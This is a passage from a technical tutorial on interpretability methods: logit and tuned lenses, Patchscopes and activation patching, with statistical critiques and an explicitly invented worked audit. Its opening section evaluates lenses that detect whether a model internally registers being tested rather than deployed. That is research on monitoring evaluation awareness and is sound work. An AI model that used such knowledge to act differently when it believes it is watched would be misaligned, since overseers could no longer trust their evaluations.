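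The table compares two of their 22 ways of scoring the lens. One uses a reconstruction of the word list from the Claude study, in which the evaluation words are "fictional" and "simulation". The other compares the probability of words such as "test", "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "deployment" and "customer". Both use the same states, layers and lens. The numbers are areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5.

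| Prompts | List from the Claude study | Extended lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench, requests with cues of testing | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers, agent tasks with hints of testing | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens seems useless with one list and moderately good with the other, probably because the lists measure different things. The model's sign mostly follows exam-like questions. It appeared on 99.7% of the multiple-choice prompts from MMLU but on only 5.0% of the prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. "Fictional" suits an invented scenario better than an exam question, so the low score is weak evidence against the lens.

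The higher score is probably too optimistic, because it is the best of 22 that Donnelly and colleagues compared on the same labels. Moreover, BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973, so a lens could score well on BBH by detecting the type of task. Without BBH, the extended lists have a median of 0.657.

The study also compared linear probes with directions unrelated to evaluation. The best probe at this position reached a median of 0.661, below the unrelated directions' 95th percentile of 0.692. An equivalent test for a lens would score many random lists of words with similar frequency. Choosing the list on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would remove the advantage of picking the best of 22.

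### Patchscopes

Patchscopes decodes a state by letting a language model process it further. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the state of interest.
2. If necessary, transform the state, for example with an affine map.
3. Run a different prompt, the target prompt, up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the state at one position with the saved one, and let the model continue.

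To find out which word a saved state represents, researchers can substitute it for the question mark in a target prompt that repeats arbitrary words, such as "lamp → lamp; seven → seven; ?". If the model continues the pattern, it outputs the word that the state represents. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this prompt predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and a trained affine map from layer 10 upwards. Other prompts extract other information. If the saved state replaces X in "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris", the state probably represented France.

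In that example, however, the second run supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching can add information, although nothing more from the source prompt can enter. They tested two-step questions that the model often got wrong, although it could do each step separately. Ordinary generation was right 19.57% of the time, and patching raised this to 50%. Patchscopes can therefore return an answer that the original run never reached. It provides evidence that information can be decoded through a nonlinear computation, but it does not show that the information had a causal role in the original run.

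The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of the same scheme. Both insert the state at the last layer, so no further computation can correct or add to it. The tuned lens first applies an affine map to the state.

### What agreement between methods can show

Li and colleagues used the logit lens to study whether a model's written reasoning shows when the model settles on its answer. After each written step, they read the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the text had already stated the answer. Across nine models, the readout and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In most of the mismatches, the model appeared to keep writing after it had settled on an answer.

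This conclusion depends on the lens, which they validated with five checks and a further comparison with a tuned lens:

| Check | Result | Bearing on intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the output at the final layer | Over 99% | None |
| Correct against incorrect answers | Lens and text agree more often when the answer is correct, in two models | Indirect |
| Logic problems with clear steps | Lens and text agree on 91.4% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B | Indirect |
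| Variation between models and tasks | Agreement between lens and text ranges from 4.4% to 91.6% | Indirect |
| Patchscopes | 75.6% agreement at middle layers, 74.7% at the final layer | Direct |
| Tuned lens | At least 99.2% agreement in four combinations of model and task | Weak, because the methods are so similar |

The three indirect checks use the study's own outcome, the agreement between lens and text. A faulty lens could also make this agreement vary between tasks, for example by rating some kinds of answer token too low.

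The comparison with Patchscopes covers 8,864 steps and is the most relevant one, but 75.6% is hard to interpret. At the middle layers, all disagreements had the same form: Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative. But a lens that never found the answer would produce exactly the same figures, because it would agree with Patchscopes on the 75.6% of steps where Patchscopes found nothing either. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

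$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement one would expect if the methods were unrelated but gave each verdict as often as they did. For a lens that always says no, $a$ and $c$ are both 75.6%, so $\kappa$ is 0.

The actual lens is probably better than that, since it assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.851 on 1,704 steps in another analysis. The comparison doesn't include the share of steps on which both methods found the answer at the middle layers. Publishing the shares for all four outcomes (both methods found it, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did) would settle the matter.

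At the final layer, the logit lens shows the model's actual prediction, yet Patchscopes gave a different result on about a quarter of steps. Those differences cannot be errors of the lens, so the two methods must partly measure different things. The rate of disagreement at middle layers is therefore not the lens's error rate either.

Li and colleagues treat their score of 61.9% as a lower bound because the lens misses some commitments. This reasoning holds only for steps after the answer appears in the text. At earlier steps, a missed commitment counts as agreement between lens and text, which raises the score.

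The 99.2% agreement with the tuned lens is weaker evidence, even though the number is higher. Both lenses read the same state through the same normalization and unembedding, so they are likely to miss the same information. The comparison also used only a yes-or-no verdict, which treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.29 as equal. Li and colleagues trained the tuned lens on just 30 examples. If training started from the identity, as in the original method, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens.

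Even dissimilar methods can agree mainly because some distinctions are easy. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared how strongly Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o preferred "true" over "false" on the same questions. One model's preference explained 66% of the variation in the other's across all questions, but only 42% or 35% among questions with the same correct answer, depending on which answer was correct. Two readouts should therefore agree within groups of prompts that share an answer, not just across groups.

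### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Other names for it include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. It takes three runs:

1. Run a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its states.
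2. Run a target prompt that differs as little as possible, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the target prompt again with one state replaced by its counterpart from the source run.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was sufficient to cause the change in this context. If $m$ is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", a convenient measure is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}.$$

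If $m$ is −4 in the target run, 6 in the source run and 3 in the patched run, the effect is 0.7. Such changes can be hard to see in probabilities. When only two answers compete, cutting the leading answer's margin from 12 logits to 8 lowers its probability only from 99.999% to 99.97%. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* warns that when an outcome is this close to its ceiling, measured effects can change sign erratically.

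Testing a particular reading of a state requires changing only the component along the readout's direction, as in the swaps from the Claude study. Copying the whole state does not validate the reading, because it moves everything else in the state too. In an example from *PatchLens*, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third in the layer-20 state at "Tower", and copying this state into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This result does not show that the France direction contributed to the change.

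*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting a prompt to create the contrast can also lead to different interpretations. It recommends replacing key tokens with comparable ones, as in the two landmark prompts, and gives tentative evidence that some other corruptions put the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

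### Results for every layer

A single score for a whole model can obscure which layers a result holds in. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used logic questions to test how faithful written reasoning is to a model's internal computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness was concentrated in a few groups of layers, such as 18 to 20 and 23 to 25, whereas in Qwen3 models it was high across most layers.

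The best layer can also change with the task. Li and colleagues removed the correct answer's direction from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at four depths and counted how often the answer switched between right and wrong:

| Task | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph planning | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 questions, so 55% is 11 of them. Testing only at 86% of the model's depth would have suggested that the direction hardly matters in mathematics.

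A useful plot shows, for every layer, the readout's score and baseline and the effects of the intervention and a control intervention. It should also mark the layer after which the model's answer no longer changes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* describes a difference between two models that arose only because the measurement came after one model's answer was already fixed.

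### A worked audit

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher claims that a model works out an intermediate concept on two-step questions like the one about Marseille. Each of the 100 questions has a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researcher chose layer 14 and a top-ten cutoff using other questions.

At layer 14, the concept appears in the lens's top ten on 60 of the 100 prompts, compared with 15 when the states are taken from other prompts. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If prompts without a readable concept produce accidental hits at the baseline rate of 15%, about 53 of the 60 hits are genuine and seven are accidental.

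The researcher then intervenes on those 60 prompts. For the Marseille question, the researcher replaces the state's component along the France direction with one along the China direction and predicts that the model will answer "Beijing". The answer changes as predicted on 24 prompts. A change of equal size along a random direction produces the predicted answer on three.

| Claim | Do the results support it? |
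|---|---|
| The lens can decode the concept at layer 14 on many of these prompts. | Yes, well above the baseline |
| Changing the concept's direction can change the answer as predicted. | Yes, on 24 of 60 prompts against 3 |
| The model uses the concept on all 60 prompts. | No, the intervention failed on 36 |
| The concept is absent on the other 40 prompts. | No, the lens may have missed it |
| The model works out the concept at layer 14. | No, this requires results from other layers |
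| The lens forecasts the model's answer. | No, the audit did not compare it with the output |
| The same holds for other tasks or models. | No, the audit covers one of each |

The 24 successes alone do not establish the original claim that the model works out the concept on the way to its answer. The swap shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the model might normally reach the answer without using it. Removing the concept without inserting another would test whether the answer depends on it. The France direction may also overlap with the one for "Paris". To test for this, the researcher can swap the answers' directions at the same layer and check that this works less well than swapping the concepts' directions.

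A random direction is also a weak control, because most random directions barely affect the output. In their experiment on Minerva-7B, Davide and Collovà added stronger controls. They removed the direction of an unrelated token or of the true answer, and neither removal corrected any of the false answers. Removing the true answer's direction disturbed the output as much as removing the false answer's, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the 11 corrections. In the invented audit, the equivalent control would insert an unrelated concept that changes the output by a similar amount.

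### Why an intervention can fail

The model may still have used the concept in the 36 failures. One possible explanation for them is backup computation, in which another part of the network restores or replaces what the intervention changed. After a swap at layer 14, for example, a later attention layer may read from "Marseille" and write "France" into the state again. The model may also have a direct association between Marseille and Paris that normally has little effect but is enough to produce the answer when the other route fails. Later full-attention layers in the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B recovered the answer in a similar way after Zeng and colleagues removed three linear-attention layers.

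To check for backup computation, the researcher can apply the same lens to the edited run. If "France" returns at layer 18, the edit has to continue through the later layers. Measuring logits shows whether the edit weakened the original answer even if the model still gives it. The researcher may also need to edit several token positions, because another position can hold a second copy of the information.

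The edited state may also be off-distribution, or unlike the states the model encountered in training. If the state still represents a French port after the swap but now represents the country as China, later layers may not respond as they would to a real question about China. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful only if the interventions that test it produce states on which the model has been trained. Edits to ordinary language models rarely guarantee this.

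Off-distribution states can produce false successes as well as failures. Li and colleagues multiplied the component along an answer's direction by $1-\alpha$, with a strength $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 or 10. A strength of 1 removes the component, but a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. In some runs at a strength of 10, the model repeated a fragment of the answer. They report results at the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability, so some answers in the table above may have changed because the intervention damaged the model's output, not because it removed a specific concept.

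The safest edit copies a component at the size it has in a real run. The researcher can then check that the edited state has a typical length, that the model still writes fluently, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If the swap passes these checks but still fails to change the answer to a prompt, a useful next test is to copy the whole state from a question about a Chinese city. If that changes the answer, the state carries information that affects the answer, but the lens direction does not capture enough of it.
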